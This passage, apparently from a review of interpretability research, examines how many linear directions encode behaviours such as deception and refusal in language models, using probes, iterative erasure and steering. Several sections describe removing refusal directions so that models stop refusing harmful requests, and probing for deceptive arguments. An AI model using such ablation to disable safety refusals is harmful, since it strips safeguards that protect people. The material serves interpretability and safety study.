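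The direction seems to influence switching in Gemma-2-9B. Adding it to the activations at layer 26 raised the share of steps that were switches from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7%. Random directions of the same size served as a control. The effect was weaker in some other models. The direction may still track something that accompanies switching, such as uncertainty. Models gave lower probabilities to animals that began a new category, and the coordinate rose as they named more animals from the current one.

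The activations also contain information about which category the model will switch to. Leckie and colleagues built a vector for each category by averaging the vectors for the animals in it. Adding one of these category vectors made Gemma-2-9B's next animal belong to the chosen category up to 68% of the time. Predicting which of *N* categories comes next could take up to *N* − 1 linear directions, even if predicting whether the model will switch takes only one.

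### Leaving out one route at a time

Holding out categories is an example of a general test in which a researcher trains a probe on every prompt family except one, scores it on the held-out family, and repeats this for each family. *Latent Undertow* (2026) does this with 29 datasets, using probes for the intent behind a prompt. The AUROC was 0.998 on familiar data, but the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on held-out datasets.

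Accuracy varied widely around that average. Its standard deviation across held-out datasets was between 0.25 and 0.30, compared with about 0.01 when the data were split at random. The AUROC average also covers only seven of the 29 datasets, because the other 22 contained a single class and AUROC requires examples of both. When a dataset has only one class, a probe can also learn the label by recognising the dataset.

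The results depend on how the researcher divides the prompts into families. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe for each of their 16 types of deception and tested every probe on artificial examples of every type. The probe trained for a type was among the best three on that type for only 8 of the 16. That is more than the three expected by chance, but it suggests that some types share a direction or that the labels don't match how the model separates types of deception. If two types share a route, leaving one out of training would make a probe look more general than it is.

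Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether training a probe on more kinds of task helps it generalise. A linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right 82.3% of the time on that dataset but 54.4% of the time on eight others. They then trained on up to 14 other kinds of task, covering 41 datasets and excluding the kinds found in the eight. Accuracy on the eight generally rose with the number of training tasks and reached about 69%. The variety of training data mattered much more than the quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

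Including training examples from the eight datasets raised accuracy to 79.1%, so about ten percentage points of error came from the lack of training on those tasks. The other 21 points could reflect facts the model didn't know, noise, or a need for a nonlinear rule. Liu and colleagues used outputs from attention heads in several layers, so the exact figures may not apply to activations from a single layer.

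### Plotting the estimate against the number of routes

Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of tasks, but their probe always used one direction. To find out whether more coordinates are needed as routes are added, one would have to plot the number of coordinates instead of accuracy.

For each topic, Bürger and colleagues subtracted the topic's mean activation, then averaged the activations of true and false statements separately. They ran PCA on these averages. With only affirmative statements, one principal component stood out and explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements added, two stood out. The number stayed at two when they added statements joined by "and" or "or" and German translations.

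This is a count of prominent directions among the differences, so it resembles the span dimension more than the separating dimension. It can also miss a weak direction. After removing the two-dimensional subspace, Bürger and colleagues trained a direction on affirmative and negated statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. When they added statements joined by "and" to the training data, this restored its performance on joined statements about other topics. The joined statements apparently added another shared direction, although no third PC stood out. Bürger and colleagues therefore claim only that the subspace has at least two dimensions.

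None of these studies plots the separating dimension itself. A researcher could do so with the following procedure:

1. Collect prompt families that each contain both outcomes. Fix the layer, token position, kind of classifier and error limit in advance.
2. Leave out each family in turn. Choose the coordinates, weights and threshold using the other families, then measure the error on the missing one.
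3. Add the missing family to the training data and check whether the same number of coordinates now meets the error limit on every family.
4. Estimate the number of coordinates needed for many random sets of one family, two families and so on. Plot the average against the number of families.
5. Report the error on the worst family as well as the average.

The third step distinguishes a wrong direction from a missing coordinate. Negation and sycophantic lies both caused probes to fail, but a new direction fixed each failure without adding a coordinate. If retraining with the same number of coordinates doesn't work and adding one does, the new family probably needs an extra coordinate.

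This comparison is informative only if the classifier is nonlinear, because with a linear classifier and two outcomes the plot could never rise above one.

The earlier example with noisy routes shows what the plot might look like. Each route to outcome B is centred at distance 3 from A along its own axis, and the error limit is 12% on every route. The table gives the number of coordinates needed as the researcher adds routes, assuming unlimited data and the best possible classifier.

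| Routes included | Span dimension | Separating dimension, noise of 1 | Separating dimension, noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 | 1 |

At a noise level of 1, the separating dimension is still rising at three or four routes, which would be a reason to look for more routes. At a noise level of 0.1, it stays at one because the direction that adds the four entries separates the outcomes almost perfectly. The span dimension rises the same way in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to tell which one applies.

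Adding a family never reduces the number of coordinates needed, so with exact counts the average on such a plot can never fall. A fall must come from estimation error, perhaps due to too few examples or a badly trained classifier. A flat plot is harder to interpret, because the added families may all use routes that were already included.

The lowest family score can be misleading if each family has too few examples. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.90 on each of 29 families, and the researcher tests it on 50 cases of each outcome per family. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.03, so we would expect the lowest of the 29 to be about 0.83 by chance alone. Testing the same probe on fresh examples from the lowest-scoring family would show whether the weakness is real.

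## Removing and adding directions

The estimates so far come from reading activations without changing them. Researchers can also count directions by removing them from stored activations until a probe can no longer predict the outcome, or by changing the activations while the model runs and observing its behaviour. Either count can differ greatly from the number of coordinates needed to separate the outcomes.

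### Repeated removal

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, a way to hide a protected attribute, such as gender, from linear classifiers. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation, so that all of them have a coordinate of 0 along it.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does no better than chance.

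The redundancy count is the number of directions removed. Removing one direction is often not enough because several directions may each capture part of the label.

The redundancy count can exceed the number of coordinates needed even when an activation contains only two copies of one signal. Let *s* be 1 for refusal and −1 for compliance, and let an activation have two entries that each equal *s* plus independent noise, with standard deviation 0.1 in the first entry and 0.2 in the second. Either entry separates the outcomes almost perfectly, so one coordinate is enough. The best linear probe gives more weight to the less noisy entry and has the direction (4, 1) before rescaling. Removing this direction leaves the coordinate along (1, −4), where the copies cancel only partly, because *s* − 4*s* = −3*s*. A second probe can therefore predict the outcome from that coordinate with over 99.9%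 accuracy. Removing the second direction leaves nothing, so the redundancy count is 2.

If both copies had the same amount of noise, the first probe would weight them equally. Removing its direction would leave only the difference between the entries, in which *s* cancels exactly, and the count would be 1. So the procedure doesn't reliably count copies either.

The result also depends on the probe. In this example, the difference of class means is (2, 2) whatever the noise, and removing that direction gives a count of 1. The same holds for any two outcomes, because removing the exact difference of means gives both the same mean, and a logistic or least-squares probe fitted to those activations then can't do better than ignore them. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) cites an argument that this single projection is more effective and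 less intrusive than repeated removal. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives a counterexample in which repeated removal is not optimal for linear regression.

The redundancy count can also be too low. In the earlier case with four equally common noisy routes, the best linear probe sums the four entries. Removing that direction makes the outcomes' means equal, so the count is 1. But meeting the 12% error limit requires three or four coordinates.

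### The same information, a different count

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the erasure count can change even when the activations contain the same information. Its example uses two independent, normally distributed quantities, *S* and *N*, and the outcome depends only on the sign of *S*.

With the activation (*S*, *N*), the first probe's direction gives *S*. Removing it leaves only *N*, so the count is 1. With the activation (*S* + *N*, *N*), the best direction is (1, −1), which also gives *S* exactly, but removing it leaves *S* + 2*N*, the coordinate along (1, 1). A probe on that coordinate is right about 65% of the time, so the count is 2. The counts differ even though a single coordinate predicts the outcome perfectly in both cases, and adding or subtracting *N* in the first entry converts one activation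 into the other.

The gap can be much larger. In one construction, the activations have eight dimensions and predicting the target takes two coordinates. Repeated removal gave a count of two when Jin and colleagues only rotated the activations. When they stretched the activations unevenly, it gave eight for all 50 random orientations at each of four strengths. Defining right angles by the activations' covariance brought the count back to two in every trial, though they don't claim this is the one correct geometry.

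Even with a practical stopping rule, the procedure can still run for more rounds than it needs. In another experiment, the probes predicted an angle from 4,000 examples, and Jin and colleagues stopped when held-out accuracy fell below limits taken from a study of video models. The angle needs two coordinates, and one round can remove both. The procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs without mixing, but averaged 5.75 rounds with mixing like that in (*S* + *N*, *N*), even with a cap of eight. Very weak mixing made no difference.

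A given model has only one set of activation coordinates, so its redundancy count is still a fact about that model and procedure. But comparing counts between models is risky, because one model's activations may be more unevenly stretched than another's.

### Up to a hundred directions for deception

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) compared such counts for deception. They had six models argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained logistic probes on the activation at the last token of each argument. Four of the models were Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, and two were DeepSeek reasoning models built on Qwen.

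| Model | Directions removed before accuracy reached chance |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | About 20 |
| Qwen 14B | Nearly 100 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Nearly 100 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, probes performed close to chance from the start, so there was little to remove. Boxo and colleagues conclude that many linear directions encode deception, and they expect to find more in more capable models.

These counts can be higher than the minimum number of directions needed to separate the outcomes. The first probe on DeepSeek 7B was right more than 90% of the time using one direction. The later rounds show that the information was still readable after that direction was removed, but they don't show whether the first probe needed more directions.

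The number of removals can far exceed the number of informative directions, because a probe fitted to limited data only approximates the direction that separates the outcomes. In activations with 4,000 entries, independent noise of standard deviation 1, and outcomes that differ by 3 along a single direction, a perfect probe would be right 93% of the time. The difference of means estimated from 200 cases of each outcome has a cosine of only about 0.43 with the true direction, so removing it leaves about 90% of the true difference in place. If every round uses new cases, the fitted probe's accuracy is 74% at first, 62% after five removals and 55% after 20. This gradual decline looks like evidence of many directions, although there is only one.

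Real studies usually reuse their cases, and real noise is less uniform, so the exact figures won't apply to them. But estimation error may account for some of the difference between models. Qwen 14B has 5,120 entries per activation and Qwen 3B has 2,048, so error can accumulate across more entries in the larger model. Running the same procedure on artificial activations with one known direction, matched for size and number of cases, would show how many removals to expect from estimation error alone.

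### Reading, adding and removing

Changing activations while the model runs, known as steering, can reveal something that no probe can, namely how the later layers use a coordinate.

In the earlier toy case, ordinary requests are at (0, 0), harmful requests at (4, 0) and blanket instructions to refuse at (0, 4). Two models could have these activations but use them differently. One refuses when the entries add up to more than 2, and the other when either entry is above 1. The table shows how many directions each task takes.

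| Task | Refuses if the sum is above 2 | Refuses if either entry is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict refusal with a linear probe | 1 | 1 |
| Cause refusal by adding | 1 | 1 |
| Prevent both kinds of refusal by removing | 1 | 2 |

Removing the direction (1, 1) turns (4, 0) into (2, −2) and (0, 4) into (−2, 2). Both now sum to 0, so the first model complies, but the second still refuses because one entry is 2. No other single direction works for the second model either. Suppressing a behaviour can therefore take more directions than reading it, and we can't tell how many more from activations alone.

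### The steering dimension of refusal

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimension as the number of directions at which control levels off. Using more directions should improve control, or at least not worsen it, up to that number, and make little difference after that. This must hold both for adding the directions, which should induce the behaviour, and for removing them, which should suppress it. A reply counts as a success only if it shows the intended behaviour and is coherent.

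They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 200 contrasting pairs for each of two kinds of refusal. For refusal triggered by safety training, they subtracted activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones. For refusal in general contexts, they compared refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless question. They then built the directions in three ways:

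- K-Means sorts the differences into clusters and uses the average of each cluster. With one cluster, this is the ordinary difference of means.
- PCA takes the leading principal components of the differences, after subtracting their average.
- Singular value decomposition does the same without subtracting the average.

The removal test used four sets of 50 prompts. One set contained harmful requests with no added instruction. Two paired harmful requests with an instruction, either to refuse harmful requests or to refuse everything. The last paired harmless requests with the instruction to refuse everything.

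Safety-triggered refusal needed only one direction. Adding it produced nearly the full effect, and removing it was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, with or without the instruction to refuse them. Using more directions added little. All three methods of building the directions (K-Means, singular value decomposition and PCA) worked in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama, possibly because it subtracts the average difference, which probably contains most of the signal.

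The same directions had little effect on refusals caused by the instruction to refuse everything. So the models seem to reach refusal by at least two routes, and a subspace that controls the first doesn't control the second. If Wang and colleagues had tested only harmful requests, they would have found a steering dimension of 1 and seen no sign of the second route.

For refusal in general contexts, even five directions did not give reliable control. In Llama, the K-Means results largely levelled off after three directions, but removal stayed ineffective on all four sets of prompts. In Qwen, removal changed how often the model refused, but with three and five directions it also made replies less coherent. Incoherent replies count as failures, so the resulting fall in the score doesn't necessarily mean weaker control over refusal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the directions may be entangled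 with more general abilities.

If control has levelled off without becoming reliable, adding more directions of the same kind may never make it reliable. Reliable control might require a different set of directions or a nonlinear change, so this result does not show that the steering dimension is six or more.

The general directions may also have been less effective because of how Wang and colleagues built them. They took these directions from activations at the end of a finished reply, but took the safety directions from activations on prompts. The general directions may therefore reflect what refusing text looks like more than what makes the model refuse. A fairer comparison would use general directions built from prompts with the blanket instruction, before any reply. This objection weakens the evidence that general refusal has many dimensions, but not the evidence for two routes, which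 comes from testing the safety directions on the other kind of refusal. Both results cover only two fairly small models.

### Refusal cones

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), seems at first to contradict the finding that one direction is enough for safety refusals. They searched for cones of refusal directions. Such a cone contains every direction made by adding several perpendicular vectors in non-negative amounts. Each of these directions should induce refusal when added and suppress it when removed. Negative amounts are excluded because reversing a vector could reverse its effect.

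They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest of these became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though more slowly in larger Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

Any one direction in a five-dimensional refusal cone is supposed to be enough to control refusal, so a model with such a cone can have a steering dimension of 1. The steering dimension is the smallest number of directions that works, while the cone's dimension is the largest number of perpendicular alternatives that the search could find.

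Such a cone can even exist in a model that uses only one linear coordinate, such as the sum of five entries. Suppose the model refuses when this sum is above 4.5, with harmful requests at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and harmless ones at the origin. Removing any one entry lowers the sum for harmful requests from 5 to 4, and removing any non-negative mixture of the entries lowers it at least as much, so the model stops refusing them. Adding a long enough vector along any of these directions raises the sum for harmless requests above 4.5, so the model refuses them. Every direction in the five-dimensional cone therefore passes both tests.

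Wollschläger and colleagues recognise that perpendicular directions may not be independent. When they removed one refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, a second one perpendicular to it became weaker in later layers, because those layers mix the two. They therefore looked for directions that could each be removed with almost no effect on the strength of the others in the activations. They found several, and removing more of them together suppressed more refusals, with diminishing returns after four.

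They take this as evidence of separate mechanisms. It does suggest that the directions contribute separately, but the model that adds five entries would give a similar result, since removing one entry leaves the others unchanged and each removal lowers the total further. The contributions could still be added into a single sum that determines the outcome.

### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

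In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the directions that safety training changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests disguised in various ways. They then fitted a linear map from its activations before training to those after, and split the change into perpendicular components. The effective rank is the smallest number of components that together account for a chosen share of the change.

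When the model was trained on examples of refusals, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. When it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the rank kept rising through the last layer. The count varies with the layer and the training method, even though both methods teach the model to refuse. The count also omits any direction that the model already had and that training did not change, such as one for recognising toxic text.

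The largest component predicted refusal well in later layers, and removing it eliminated the trained model's refusals. Smaller components had narrower roles. One responded to a hypothetical tone and another to role-play. Removing a third component stopped the model from refusing one family of disguised requests but did not change how it handled the others.

Without that family of prompts, removing the third component would have appeared to have no effect, and a researcher would have had no reason to count it.

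Pan and colleagues also searched the first 100 components at each layer for the best predictor of refusal. In early layers, this component came closer to an ordinary probe's accuracy than the largest component did, even though it was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. Choosing the best of 100 inflates accuracy somewhat, but a similar search among components of the activations themselves failed, so selection probably doesn't fully explain the result. As with the two noisy copies, several directions can each predict the outcome even when one would be enough.

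### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts, which gave 11 refusal directions. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy formed one cluster, while those for incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities formed another.

Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. Removing directions had different results. The table gives the range across the 11 directions, followed by the result for one direction built from a mixture of all the categories.

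| Intervention and measure | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one category's direction: harmful prompts refused | 50–97% | 65–100% | 92–100% |
| Removing one category's direction: refusals reversed | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| Removing the mixed direction: refusals reversed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The close agreement in the first row is partly a ceiling effect. At the strengths used, the models also refused most harmless prompts, which left little room for the directions to differ. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at weaker strengths, and found that the directions for some categories outside safety take effect more gradually. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left the refusal rate at 50%, the same as without steering.

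The removal results are less consistent. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety prompts, but refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% remained for other categories. In the pooled test, however, their main safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. The pooled figures also fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' success with one direction, although the models and prompts differ.

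A shared component could explain why adding and removing directions give such different results. If each category adds 1 to a shared entry of the activation and 1 to an entry of its own, the directions for two categories are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. If refusal depends only on the shared entry, adding either direction has the same effect. But removing the first direction from an activation of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half of the shared signal remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Removing the average of all the categories' directions reduces the shared signal to 0 in every category.

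Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation with a few features from a large set. They found a core of features shared across refusal categories and others specific to a subject or style of refusal. The specific features affected how the model refused. Some steering directions made it stress that it isn't human, while others made it express confusion or cite safety. One direction may be enough to control whether the model refuses, but controlling the style as well could take more, because there are then more than two outcomes.

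### Steering vectors are not unique

Adding different vectors can have the same effect for a more general reason. For a small enough change, the effect on any single score, such as the log odds of refusal, is the dot product of the added vector and the score's gradient with respect to the activation. If the score responds only to the first entry, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), although their cosine is only about 0.2. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a researcher can add any of 4,095 independent directions to a steering vector without changing its effect on a given score.

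Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument from one score to the model's whole output. If a direction doesn't affect the later layers' output, adding it to a steering vector has no observable effect. Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect, and we can't tell from behaviour which one represents the trait. The proof relies on a linear approximation, so it applies to small changes.

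Their experiments covered two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they compared the difference of means with the first principal component. The cosine between these two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the average trait scores the directions produced never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

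This is reasonable evidence that different vectors can shift a trait by similar amounts, but weaker evidence that the difference between them has no effect on the model. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length changed the next-token scores by 85% to 105% as much as the original steering had. In Llama, the range was 54% to 84%. Replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more, which Venkatesh and Kurapath take as support for their view. But replacing a vector moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding a perpendicular one, which would account for nearly all of the gap in Qwen and part of it in Llama. In another test, adding a perpendicular vector shifted the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations.

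The weaker claim is enough to explain how several refusal directions can each work, but only when they are added. If the model that responds only to the first entry has an activation of (4, 0), removing the direction (1, 0) lowers the first entry to 0, but removing the direction of (1, 5) lowers it only to about 3.8. Two vectors can therefore have the same effect when added and very different effects when removed, which is a good reason for Wang and colleagues to require both tests.
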